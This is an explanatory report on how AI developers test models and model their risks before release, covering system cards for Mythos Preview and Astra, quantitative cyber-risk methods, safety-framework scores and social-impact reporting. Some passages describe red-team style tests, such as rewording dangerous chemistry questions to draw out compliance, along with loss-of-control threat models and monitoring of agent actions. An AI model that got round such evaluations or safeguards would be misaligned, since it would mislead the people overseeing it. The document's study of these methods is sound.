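# How AI developers divide effort between building capabilities and modelling and testing their effects before release

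## What is done before an AI model is released

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day. Before releasing a model, they divide their effort between making it more capable and finding out what it can already do and what will follow once many people use it. The second kind of work includes pre-deployment testing, which the developer or others carry out before release, and a good deal of reasoning about the world outside the laboratory, which no test of the model can replace. Most of what the public learns about either comes from the system card, a report the developer publishes with a model on how it tested the model and what it found.

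### One model from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a useful example because the company changed its procedure for it and explained why. According to the system card, the model first went through pretraining, in which it learned from public web text, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Anthropic then trained it further, in a phase called post-training, with the aim of making it an assistant that behaves as the company intends. Anthropic also hires workers through outside platforms to choose between model answers and to try to provoke bad ones.

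During training, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Testers evaluate several checkpoints and the final version to see how the results change. Some tests use a "helpful only" version without safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's knowledge when it refuses to answer.

Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company, comes next and can start well before release. Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, so Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely. Reviewers wanted assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Staff got access on 24 February, more than a month before the public announcement. OpenAI has since introduced a similar process. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model released in September, describes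 "blocking" evaluations of the model's behaviour before internal use, then a period of restricted use before most staff could use Astra as a coding agent.

Before the announcement, Anthropic also gave several third-party evaluators, including government bodies, access to Mythos Preview to examine risks involving cyberattacks, loss of human control, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

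Under a fixed procedure, Anthropic's subject specialists then wrote up the findings and asked colleagues for criticism. The final determination fell to the Responsible Scaling Officer, a post under the company's safety framework. That framework is a written policy on which test results require which safeguards, or a halt. The officer had to decide how far the new model changed the company's last published assessment of risk. The conclusion was that catastrophic risk remained low, but Anthropic admitted that the model had reached the ceiling of many of the objectively scored tests, which left the company relying on noisy trends and its own staff's impressions.

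Anthropic nevertheless decided not to release Mythos Preview generally, though it states that its framework did not require this. It decided this because it had discovered that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, and because of how it judged attackers would use that ability. Instead, it gave the model to about 50 partners for defensive work.

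Besides releasing or withholding a model, a developer can delay it or restrict its use. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) describes a later model in two forms: Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, then limited its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

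### Testing a model, modelling a risk, assessing an effect

Three activities run through these stages, and public discussion often treats them as one.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an example. The company ran its model Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100 percent. Because the model might have seen the answers in its training data, OpenAI assembled a new set of 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then directed it to attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it built complete attacks. OpenAI compared these results with its written definition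 of the "Critical" level and concluded that Astra met it.

Evaluation gives strong evidence about the model, but it does not estimate how many attacks will take place, against whom, or how much harm they will cause. Estimating those requires a scenario, which is a concrete, step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to an effect in the world, and then a risk model, which attaches a probability and a size of harm to each step. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how evaluation and risk modelling connect under the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for developers (CSET, 2025). A developer first identifies a risk and writes scenarios for it. It then gathers evidence from evaluations of the model, scientific literature, incident records and interviews, and models how each scenario might unfold after release. It uses this work to estimate probability and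 severity, and compares the estimates with limits that it fixed in advance. It may release the model only if every risk falls within those limits. The risk modelling should also determine which evaluations are worth running.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. This finding covers organisations in general, and the largest developers do better on a few dangers. For instance, one of Anthropic's "threat models" specifies an actor (people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree), an act (making or obtaining a known chemical or biological weapon and using it) and a scale of harm. The system card describes the resulting risk as "very low but not negligible", but readers can't tell from this phrase what numerical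 estimate, if any, it is based on.

The third activity is assessing effects on users, work and institutions, with users getting the most attention. OpenAI tested Astra on difficult conversations with people under 18 in six categories, including eating disorders, self-harm and emotional reliance on the model, and reported improvement over the previous model in all six. These tests score whether the model's answers follow OpenAI's rules for teenagers, not how a teenager fares after six months of daily conversation. OpenAI also warns that the scores do not indicate how often such problems occur in ordinary use.

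Developers assess effects on work and institutions less directly. Anthropic has a threat model for AI that could automate the work of top research teams and so upset the global balance of power, which is an effect on institutions. But the threshold it applied to Mythos Preview was whether the model could compress two years of progress in AI research into one, which is a measure of capability and speed. An assessment of effects would also have to cover who gains or loses jobs and which institutions can't keep up.

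### Direct and cascading effects

The difference matters because many effects of a model are indirect. Direct effects come from using the model, while cascading effects arise when people, firms or other systems react to an earlier effect. Mythos Preview provides an unusually well-documented case.

The direct effect was that finding software flaws became fast. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May on the defensive programme, reports that the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws it had rated serious and found that 90.6 percent were real.

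Open-source software, which anyone can use and inspect for free, often depends on a handful of volunteer maintainers to fix its flaws. Some of them asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write patches. On 22 May, the company's public tally listed 1,596 reported flaws, 97 of them known to be patched (figures preserved by Openwall, 2026, which hosts mailing lists for open-source security). By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches. The number reported but not known to be patched had roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, even though the share known to be patched had doubled from 6 to 12 percent.

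These are Anthropic's own figures and need to be read with care. The company sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, so some will be false alarms, and it misses some fixes that maintainers don't announce. Both errors make the backlog of unfixed flaws look larger than it is. VulnCheck, a security firm, found 18 cases in which maintainers had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complains that the company withholds the details an outsider would need to check the data. According to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026), the security firm Tuskira calculated that about 16.5 flaws are found for each one repaired. This much-repeated ratio also comes from Anthropic's counts (1,596 divided by 97), and the November totals would give about 8 to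 1.

Better support comes from maintainers who have no stake in the programme. The team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* that its security inbox went from around nine reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, had spent the previous year fighting worthless AI-written reports, but in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* he describes getting too many good reports to handle in time. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) told an audience in October that each report takes hours to days to assess, while the fix is usually quick once he has confirmed the flaw. On his account, the scarce resource is the attention of the few people who know the code.

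Different people run the same tools and find the same flaws. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, complaining of "enormous duplication". Maintainers normally keep a reported flaw secret until a patch exists. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the traffic-balancing software HAProxy, says he and others are giving up this practice for flaws that widely available tools can find, since anyone may publish the same discovery the next day. Mythos Preview is not the only cause. Stenberg ended curl's cash rewards for reports at the start of 2026, before Anthropic announced the model, and several developers now sell tools that find flaws.

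Flaws found with AI models have been fixed faster when the code's owner makes the repairs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Business customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that Anthropic built on a less capable model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies repairing their own code, while open-source projects usually need volunteers and a slower process of private disclosure.

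No one could have predicted that contrast from an ExploitBench score. Predicting the backlog would have required knowing how many maintainers there are and how long each report takes them, and neither is a property of the model. The restricted release did not prevent the backlog, since the reports in Anthropic's tally came from the defensive programme itself.

### Counting the effort

A developer can use people, money, compute (the use of processors to train or run models) and calendar time for any of this work, and an outsider could in principle measure each. These resources are poor substitutes for one another. For example, an uplift trial measures how much better or faster people do a task with the model than without it, and extra processors do little to speed up the participants. Knowing that a review took 24 hours doesn't show whether three people or 300 took part. Time can also run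 short even when the other resources are plentiful. The card that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 has a section headed "On evaluation integrity under time pressure".

Even someone with full access to a developer's accounts would have to decide whether each item counts as building capabilities or testing their effects. OpenAI used the perfect ExploitBench score as part of its case that Astra had reached a dangerous level. The same result was also one of the launch claims that analysts at Futurum Group list beside Astra's results in mathematics and abstract reasoning. Outside testing also serves both safety and advertising. On OpenAI's product page for Astra, the software company Cognition, a customer, reports the model's leading result on Cognition's internal benchmark. Anthropic now offers qualifying customers the tools that it and its partners used to run Mythos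 Preview on other people's code.

The label "safety" covers more than the study of a model's effects. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra lists seven points, including training that makes the model harder to trick, encryption of its checkpoints, and automatic monitoring of its actions after release, the last "with significant compute cost". All of this may well reduce harm. Some of it also makes a better product, since a business will not hand its email to an agent that any malicious web page can redirect. But all seven points concern the model's conduct or the safeguards around it, and none traces the model's effects on people such as the maintainers of curl. Counting all safety work would therefore greatly overstate the effort that goes into modelling consequences. Counting only the hours spent writing scenarios would understate it, because a scenario about cyberattacks is guesswork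 until somebody has tested whether the model can carry one out.

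## How scenarios and risk models trace effects on society

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats capability scores, such as Astra's on ExploitBench, as inputs to a risk model and never as its output. Most of the information missing from a score is about people, such as what attackers want and how well their targets defend themselves.

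Two models with identical scores carry different risks if anyone can use one but only selected partners can use the other. An ability may also seem harmless until an attacker pairs it with another, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out.

Staff use a safety framework to decide when to add safeguards, but nobody can say how much harm the safeguards prevent until someone has estimated the harm. Aviation regulators set limits on the risk itself. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Murray and colleagues want developers to be able to make similar claims, such as that if a model scores above a certain level, they are 90 percent confident that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion.

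### From a scenario to a sum of money

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies a six-step method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Many of the researchers work at SaferAI, which studies how to manage risks from AI.

The modellers first choose scenarios, describing each by its actor, its target and its vector, meaning the type of attack. Actors range from hobbyists to the most capable state agencies. Combining the categories gives 560 possibilities, so the modellers discard the implausible ones, such as a hobbyist attacking a well-guarded defence network, and favour attacks that have happened often and that an AI model could make easier. The nine that remain include phishing by amateurs, ransomware attacks on small firms, sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by states. The selection relies on past attacks, so it could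 miss new kinds, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars. Murray and colleagues accept this because they look only 12 months ahead.

The modellers then break each scenario into quantities that somebody can estimate. The basic formula is:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The probability that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the probabilities of its steps, because the attacker has to complete them all. For cyberattacks, the modellers take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker tactics such as gaining initial access, moving through the victim's network and copying data out. They include a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. If an attacker has two independent routes to the same goal, with probabilities of success a and b, the probability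 that at least one works is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

Breaking a scenario into finer steps gives experts small, well-defined questions, which they find easier to answer, and shows where an attack could be stopped. But each added step increases the work, and experts may each picture a different attack, so that their combined answers don't describe any attack that could happen.

The modellers next estimate the baseline, which is the level of damage without any help from AI. They draw on police and government statistics, reports from security firms, press coverage and case studies, mostly covering years before attackers used AI widely. An outside specialist reviews each scenario. To test whether this review catches mistakes, the researchers gave one specialist twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging, but it was a single test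 of one reviewer. The data are a bigger worry, because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations.

The modellers used benchmarks to estimate what AI adds. They consider uplift trials and expert attempts to provoke harmful behaviour more informative, but both are expensive and go out of date when the next model appears. They picked Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real flaws for which companies had offered rewards. They excluded benchmarks on which the best models already score close to the maximum, because their scores no longer distinguish one model from another. By that rule, ExploitBench became unusable when Astra scored 100 percent on it. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people, which phishing depends on.

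Experts estimate how benchmark performance translates into risk. For each of about five tasks of increasing difficulty, the modellers ask them a question such as "If this were the hardest task an AI model could solve, how likely is it that a criminal group with full access to that model could write the necessary malware?" The experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. They then discuss their answers and revise them. The finished mapping covers AI models that don't exist yet, so in principle a developer could look up the risk of its next model without asking the experts again.

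The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer turns each expert's range into a probability distribution, then many times over draws a random value for every quantity and multiplies them. The results form a spread of possible yearly damage. Each run uses only one expert's estimates, so if an expert is pessimistic about every step, the result reflects that.

That spread shows how unsure the experts are about average yearly damage, but leaves out how much damage varies by chance from year to year. Murray and colleagues warn that this probably understates the risk where rare attacks do enormous damage, and they recommend modelling those attacks separately.

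### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose criminals attempt a certain attack 40 times a year. Each attempt has four steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success, and a successful attack costs its victim $10 million. The chance of completing all four steps is 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, so an average of 2.5 attacks succeed each year and cause $25 million in damage.

Now an AI model raises the chance at every step to 0.6. Total damage more than doubles because the gains multiply across the steps. The table adds two reactions: more attackers try because attacks are easier, and defenders strengthen one of the steps.

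| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance at each step | Successful attacks a year | Yearly damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.5 | $25 million |
| AI helps attackers | 40 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 5.2 | $52 million |
| More attackers join | 80 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 10.4 | $104 million |
| Defenders respond as well | 80 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 | 5.2 | $52 million |

With both reactions, damage returns to $52 million, but there are twice as many attacks, and defenders have spent money that the total doesn't include. If only the defenders had reacted, damage would have been about $26 million, hardly more than without AI. So estimated damage for the same AI model, with the same benchmark scores, ranges from about $26 million to $104 million depending on which reactions the analyst includes.

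Murray and colleagues capture some of this by letting experts who estimate the number of attackers allow for newcomers whom a capable AI model would attract. But the calculation doesn't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, even though the researchers expect easier attacks to draw more people in. The calculation also holds defences fixed, and the cyber study presents its rising number of successful attacks as what to expect if defenders don't improve.

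The steps also may not be independent. Suppose again that the average chance of success at each step is 0.5, but that half of the attempts come from skilled attackers with a 0.8 chance at every step and half from unskilled ones with a 0.2 chance. The chance of completing all four steps is then the average of 0.8⁴ and 0.2⁴, or about 0.21. Yearly damage rises from $25 million to $82 million, even though the average chance at each step is still 0.5.

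The remedy is to ask how likely an attacker is to complete each step, given that they have completed the earlier ones. In this example the right answers would be 0.5, 0.68, 0.76 and 0.79, because the attackers who reach the later steps are mostly skilled. Murray and colleagues ask their experts to condition each step on the previous one. But the experts have to make the adjustment in their heads, and one who pictures a typical attacker at each step would underestimate the overall probability by a factor of three.

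### What the estimates cost, and how far they differ

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine accepted. They worked on only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small firms. That scenario had ten quantities to estimate at each of five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, then go through them again after a discussion. A single scenario can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both cybercrime and AI.

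To cover the other eight scenarios, the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five fictional specialists with different backgrounds. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values. On the scenario that the human panel had also estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the panel's on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often much lower, by up to 70 percent. The formula multiplies three such quantities, so estimates that are 54 percent lower on each give a total about a tenth as large. In some cases, human and simulated experts differed more than tenfold on how much AI increases the total risk.

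Human experts also gave odd answers. One estimated a quantity at a third of its baseline value, apparently ignoring the baseline, and another gave the same figure for every level of AI capability. The simulated experts sometimes estimated less danger from a more capable AI model than from a weaker one, even though the stronger model can do everything the weaker one can.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the calculations showed AI models of 2025 increasing the risk above the baseline. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs, but this result depends on simulated experts and on benchmarks that don't measure deception. In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large firms, the calculations showed AI reducing the risk. The simulated experts' explanation was that clumsy AI tools would hinder the attackers. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause.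 The baseline ranges for some quantities had long upper tails, which raise the average. The simulated experts often replaced these with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which could lower the average even if AI made no difference.

The researchers advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They published the figures so that specialists can see where they disagree, which is hard to do with a verbal rating like Anthropic's for Mythos Preview. If someone predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses stay the same, others can look for the faulty estimate.

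For this work, a developer mainly needs the time of a small group of people. It can simulate more experts by adding computing power, but it can't find out that way whether they are right.

### Networks, risk bands and underwriters

Other researchers have made different compromises between precision and coverage. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), by Krystal Jackson, Deepika Raman and colleagues, proposes using Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables, in which the probability of each variable depends on those that point to it. When analysts enter new evidence, such as an incident report, the connected estimates change. Murray and colleagues also use a simple network for their final calculation, but Jackson, Raman and colleagues want networks that represent the wider system of causes and include defensive measures as separate variables.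 These networks would estimate the probability that an AI-enabled threat has crossed a limit fixed in advance, and that estimate could then trigger a pause in release or an audit.

The networks need many probabilities. A variable with two possible states needs 8 if three other two-state variables influence it, and 1,024 if ten do. Data for most of these don't exist, so experts have to guess. A standard network also can't contain a feedback loop like the one in the worked example, where more attacks made defenders strengthen a step, which would discourage some attackers. To represent this, analysts would have to copy the network for each month, let January's attacks influence February's defences, and get estimates for every month. Jackson, Raman and colleagues expect early networks to be small or medium-sized and to answer narrow questions.

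In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which used probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear power plant. Its analysts worked backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and forwards from an initial fault to its possible outcomes. They could do this because they knew the parts of a reactor and the main ways each could fail. Nobody has a similar list of parts and failures for an AI model that people use for almost anything. Ziosi and colleagues note that a frontier system's capabilities also depend on how people instruct it and which tools and other software they connect to it.

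*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) replaces the parts list with a catalogue of an AI system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the access and tools it has, and the areas of society it could affect. Assessors use a workbook to go through the catalogue, looking for harms from what the system does well and from what it does badly. They trace from causes to harms and from harms back to causes. They then give each danger a broad band of likelihood and severity instead of an exact figure, and collect the results in a report card.

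This approach requires no long record of past losses and may reveal a danger that a list of nine scenarios would leave out, but it is less precise. The bands span orders of magnitude, so the $25 million and $52 million in the worked example could easily fall into the same one, and a developer could not use the bands to choose between two modest safeguards. Murray and colleagues add that the approach may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

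Scenarios and risk models cover only harms that somebody has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Analysts who rely on past losses see only the first kind, so the paper proposes that one team write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate how likely each is and what it would cost. Decision-makers would receive a summary, and the teams would keep repeating the process to identify more possible events. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to calm some fears as well, because a story looks less likely once its writers have spelled out every step.

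The mathematics starts from a standard insurance model, in which the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the random number of events up to time t, and each Z is the random loss from one of them. To use the formula, underwriters must know roughly what a loss would look like, but for an unprecedented AI catastrophe they have only the narrative.

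Carpenter and colleagues offer a precedent from terrorism insurance. In 2024 a US government programme asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. It gave them the amount of explosive and the wind direction, and asked for the likely losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. Insurers could estimate these because they know which buildings and employees they cover. The programme didn't ask how likely such an attack was, so the exercise is a good precedent for estimating the size of a loss but not its probability, which is the harder part of what underwriters would have to do for AI.

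### What 22 experts could not settle

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Murray and Wisakanto, who build these methods, co-wrote the paper, so they are partly judging their own work, but they are still critical of it.

The most serious problem with these risk models is validation. Insurers can compare a model of flood damage with records of past floods, but the AI catastrophes that concern Jackson and colleagues have not happened, and the purpose of the models is to avoid waiting for them. The participants suggested checking single parts of a model instead. For instance, researchers could run an uplift trial with novice hackers on one step of an attack and compare the result with the experts' estimate. They could also vary the inputs to see whether the conclusions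 hold, though a model with stable conclusions could still be wrong.

At least one existing estimate can be tested. Murray and colleagues' ransomware model predicts that once AI models can reliably solve the BountyBench tasks, "double extortion", in which criminals both encrypt and steal a victim's data, will rise substantially. The researchers expect the rise to be large enough for firms that track cyberattacks to notice. Even then, the firms would struggle to prove that AI had caused it, because AI models and criminal habits are changing at the same time. As attackers build AI into their ordinary work, nobody can observe what they would have achieved without it, either.

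Workshop participants also discussed steps that depend on each other. Most current risk models treat the quantities in these steps as independent, although an AI model that writes good malware probably also helps attackers avoid detection. A risk model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten quantities has 45. Estimating each relationship separately adds new guesses, which can introduce more error than they remove. Several participants doubted that detailed models are worth building with so little data, since the models may look more precise than they are.

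Using AI models as experts is circular, because a developer would rely on one AI system to estimate the danger of another that works much the same way and learned from similar data. Any blind spot they share would go unnoticed. The participants still wanted to investigate the idea because qualified people are scarce.

Any set of scenarios covers only part of what could go wrong, so many of the resulting totals are probably best read as minimum estimates. A minimum is useful for comparing safeguards, but it can't show that a new AI model's risk is below a limit, which is what a developer would most like to know before release.

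The participants were more hopeful about using several imperfect models side by side, as weather forecasters do. Two models might disagree widely about yearly damage but agree on which safeguard would help most. The worked example gives some support for this, because halving the chance of success at one step halves the damage whether criminals make 40 attempts a year or 4,000. A defender can therefore compare safeguards without knowing the number of attempts. The comparison fails if attackers switch to another route.

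The participants generally agreed that a risk model needs revising whenever something important changes, such as when a much more capable AI model is released or a new kind of attack is discovered, and not only at fixed dates. In 2026, that would have meant revisions for Mythos Preview and again for Astra, with each scenario that needed new estimates taking up to a month of scarce experts' time. The participants doubted that the field has the resources to keep up.

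### Effects without an attacker

The scenario method and the Bayesian networks deal mainly with catastrophic misuse. Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for bias or labour-market disruption, and Jackson and colleagues leave job losses outside the scope of their paper. So far, Murray and colleagues have tested their method in depth only for cyberattacks, but they think it can extend to the other risks that the EU's Code of Practice asks developers to model: biological and similar weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They reason that all four risks involve an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. According to Jackson and colleagues, the areas other than cyberattacks lack a shared catalogue of steps like MITRE ATT&CK.

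Effects on work don't fit this pattern because they don't come from attempts that succeed or fail. Suppose that a new AI model drafts routine contracts as well as a junior lawyer does. Law firms might hire fewer juniors, which could leave them short of experienced lawyers ten years later. They might also lower their prices, win clients who previously couldn't afford a lawyer, and need more staff as a result. In a ransomware scenario, analysts know that every completed attack is a loss and disagree only about how many there will be. In the contract scenario, they can't say whether employment will rise or fall until they know how firms and clients react.

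Effects on users' welfare are hard to model for a different reason. If someone comes to depend on an AI model for company, the harm may build up over months of conversations, none of which is harmful alone. There is no step at which a safeguard could stop the harm, and no obvious unit for measuring it. Researchers would have to follow real people over time to estimate it, and they can collect much of that evidence only after release.

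Wisakanto and colleagues' catalogue starts partly from the areas of society that a system could affect, so assessors using it could at least record a danger to institutions such as courts or elections. They would still have to judge how likely the danger is with little data, and their judgement would be out of date if an institution changed its rules in response.

Jackson and colleagues suggest using agent-based modelling to study attackers and defenders who keep adapting. In this technique, a computer simulates many separate actors who respond to one another. In principle, the actors could also be employers and job seekers. Such a simulation can include feedback loops, which a standard Bayesian network can't. But modellers have to decide in advance how each actor will respond, and for a new technology that is usually what is in dispute. A simulated labour market may look convincing and still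 depend on one wrong assumption about how fast firms adopt AI.

Some cascading effects can be predicted with simple arithmetic. Suppose each message to the OpenSSL team's security inbox takes eight hours to handle. The rise from about nine messages a month to roughly 70 then increases the monthly work from 72 hours to 560, or from half of one person's time to the full time of three or four people. Anyone who expected that many reports and knew the size of the team could have foreseen the strain. But they could not have predicted from this calculation that some maintainers would stop keeping flaws secret until they had a patch.

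## What developers examine before release and what they leave out

Developers' safety frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes. Twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025. Stelling, Murray and colleagues found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that most of these companies monitor two to four dangers from a short list: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. The list does not include unemployment or emotional dependence on chatbots.

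OpenAI and Meta publish their criteria for including a danger. For instance, it has to be plausible, severe and new, and its harm has to be "instantaneous or irremediable". A gradual harm, such as a law firm running out of experienced lawyers or a teenager coming to rely on a chatbot, meets that last condition only if it can't be remedied. Neither company explains how the dangers it leaves out fail the criteria.

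### Thresholds and scenarios

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and who makes the decisions. Scores run from 0 to 100 percent, and "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". The median total was 18 percent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

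The table compares five of the frameworks as they stood in 2025.

| Company | Total score | Main risks covered | Concrete scenarios in the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Weapons of mass destruction, automated AI research | None |
| OpenAI | 33% | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | None |
| Meta | 21% | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | For each catastrophic outcome it lists |
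| Google DeepMind | 20% | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research | None |
| xAI | 16% | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control | Five steps towards a biological or chemical weapon |

In one of Meta's scenarios, an AI model breaks into a company's fully updated network and steals its secrets without human help, for much less than criminals would charge. Meta says a model could do this if it could solve hard hacking puzzles as well as a professional, so testers know to look for that ability. No company, including Meta, publishes a probability or severity score for its scenarios, so nobody can calculate an expected loss from them.

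xAI scored 31 percent on risk modelling, second only to Meta's 41 percent, and 5 percent on treating risks, the lowest of all twelve. A company can evidently describe the path to a weapon and promise very little to block it. xAI's draft framework also contained capability thresholds. The final version, which came out in August 2025, dropped them, a month after xAI had released a model, Grok 4, that exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

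The other three companies rely on thresholds, some of them fairly exact. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. But eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on numerical thresholds, and many use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without quantifying them. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept.

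Ten of the twelve companies also scored 10 percent or less on monitoring risks outside the model, such as better-equipped criminals. A company that tracks only its model's scores would miss a rise in the number of attackers, like the one in the worked example. None of the twelve has a real process for discovering kinds of danger not yet on its list.

These scores measure only written promises, which a company may exceed or ignore. xAI, for example, promised to share test results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, a report much like a system card. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, which came third. The scores cover only the twelve companies that had published a framework. Six others had also promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one but hadn't done so, and DeepSeek and Alibaba never made that promise.

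Anthropic has since replaced the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that Stelling and colleagues scored. Under the new version, from February 2026, it publishes a risk report every three to six months with its threat models, evidence and safeguards. One report has separate threat models for producing known chemical or biological weapons and for producing new ones, so Anthropic now describes some scenarios outside the policy document. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the reports but calls the policy a plan of action because Anthropic can change it at any time.

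### What system cards add

System cards cover more of ordinary life than frameworks do. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports on the model's abilities in web research and the life sciences, and on how it handles harmful requests, harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and longer conversations. It also covers child safety, self-harm, eating disorders and political bias. All of these tests examine the model's answers. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call for more uplift trials, which measure how using a model changes what people can do.

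A test result also depends on whether the safeguards were on. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should publish results with and without safeguards. They asked four models, all now old, questions about dangerous chemistry, then reworded the questions as requests that someone building a weapon might make. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70 to 75 percent of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. Anyone who saw only the knowledge scores would have thought the two models equally dangerous.

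Even with a full set of test results, a developer needs to explain why they support its conclusions about safety. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a June 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, criticises developers for publishing strong scores on biology and hacking and then declaring the model safe, usually without explaining why such scores indicate safety. Anthropic's later move to threat models partly addresses this criticism, because a threat model at least specifies which actor would need which ability.

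*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the widest survey of what developers report about social effects. The researchers collected 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources from after release, most of them by outsiders. They scored these on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. They gave a 0 for no mention, a 1 for a vague mention, a 2 for a result with little explanation of the method, and a 3 for enough detail for readers to interpret the result. They also interviewed ten people at companies and non-profit organisations that develop models.

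Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of that gap comes from how Reuel and colleagues built the sample. They found outside studies by searching for each subject, so a study of bias was included because it had tested for bias, while a developer's report was included whether or not it mentioned bias. The developers' score is low even without the comparison. In a smaller sample, Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Only about 8 percent of developers' reports mentioned the people who label data or moderate content.

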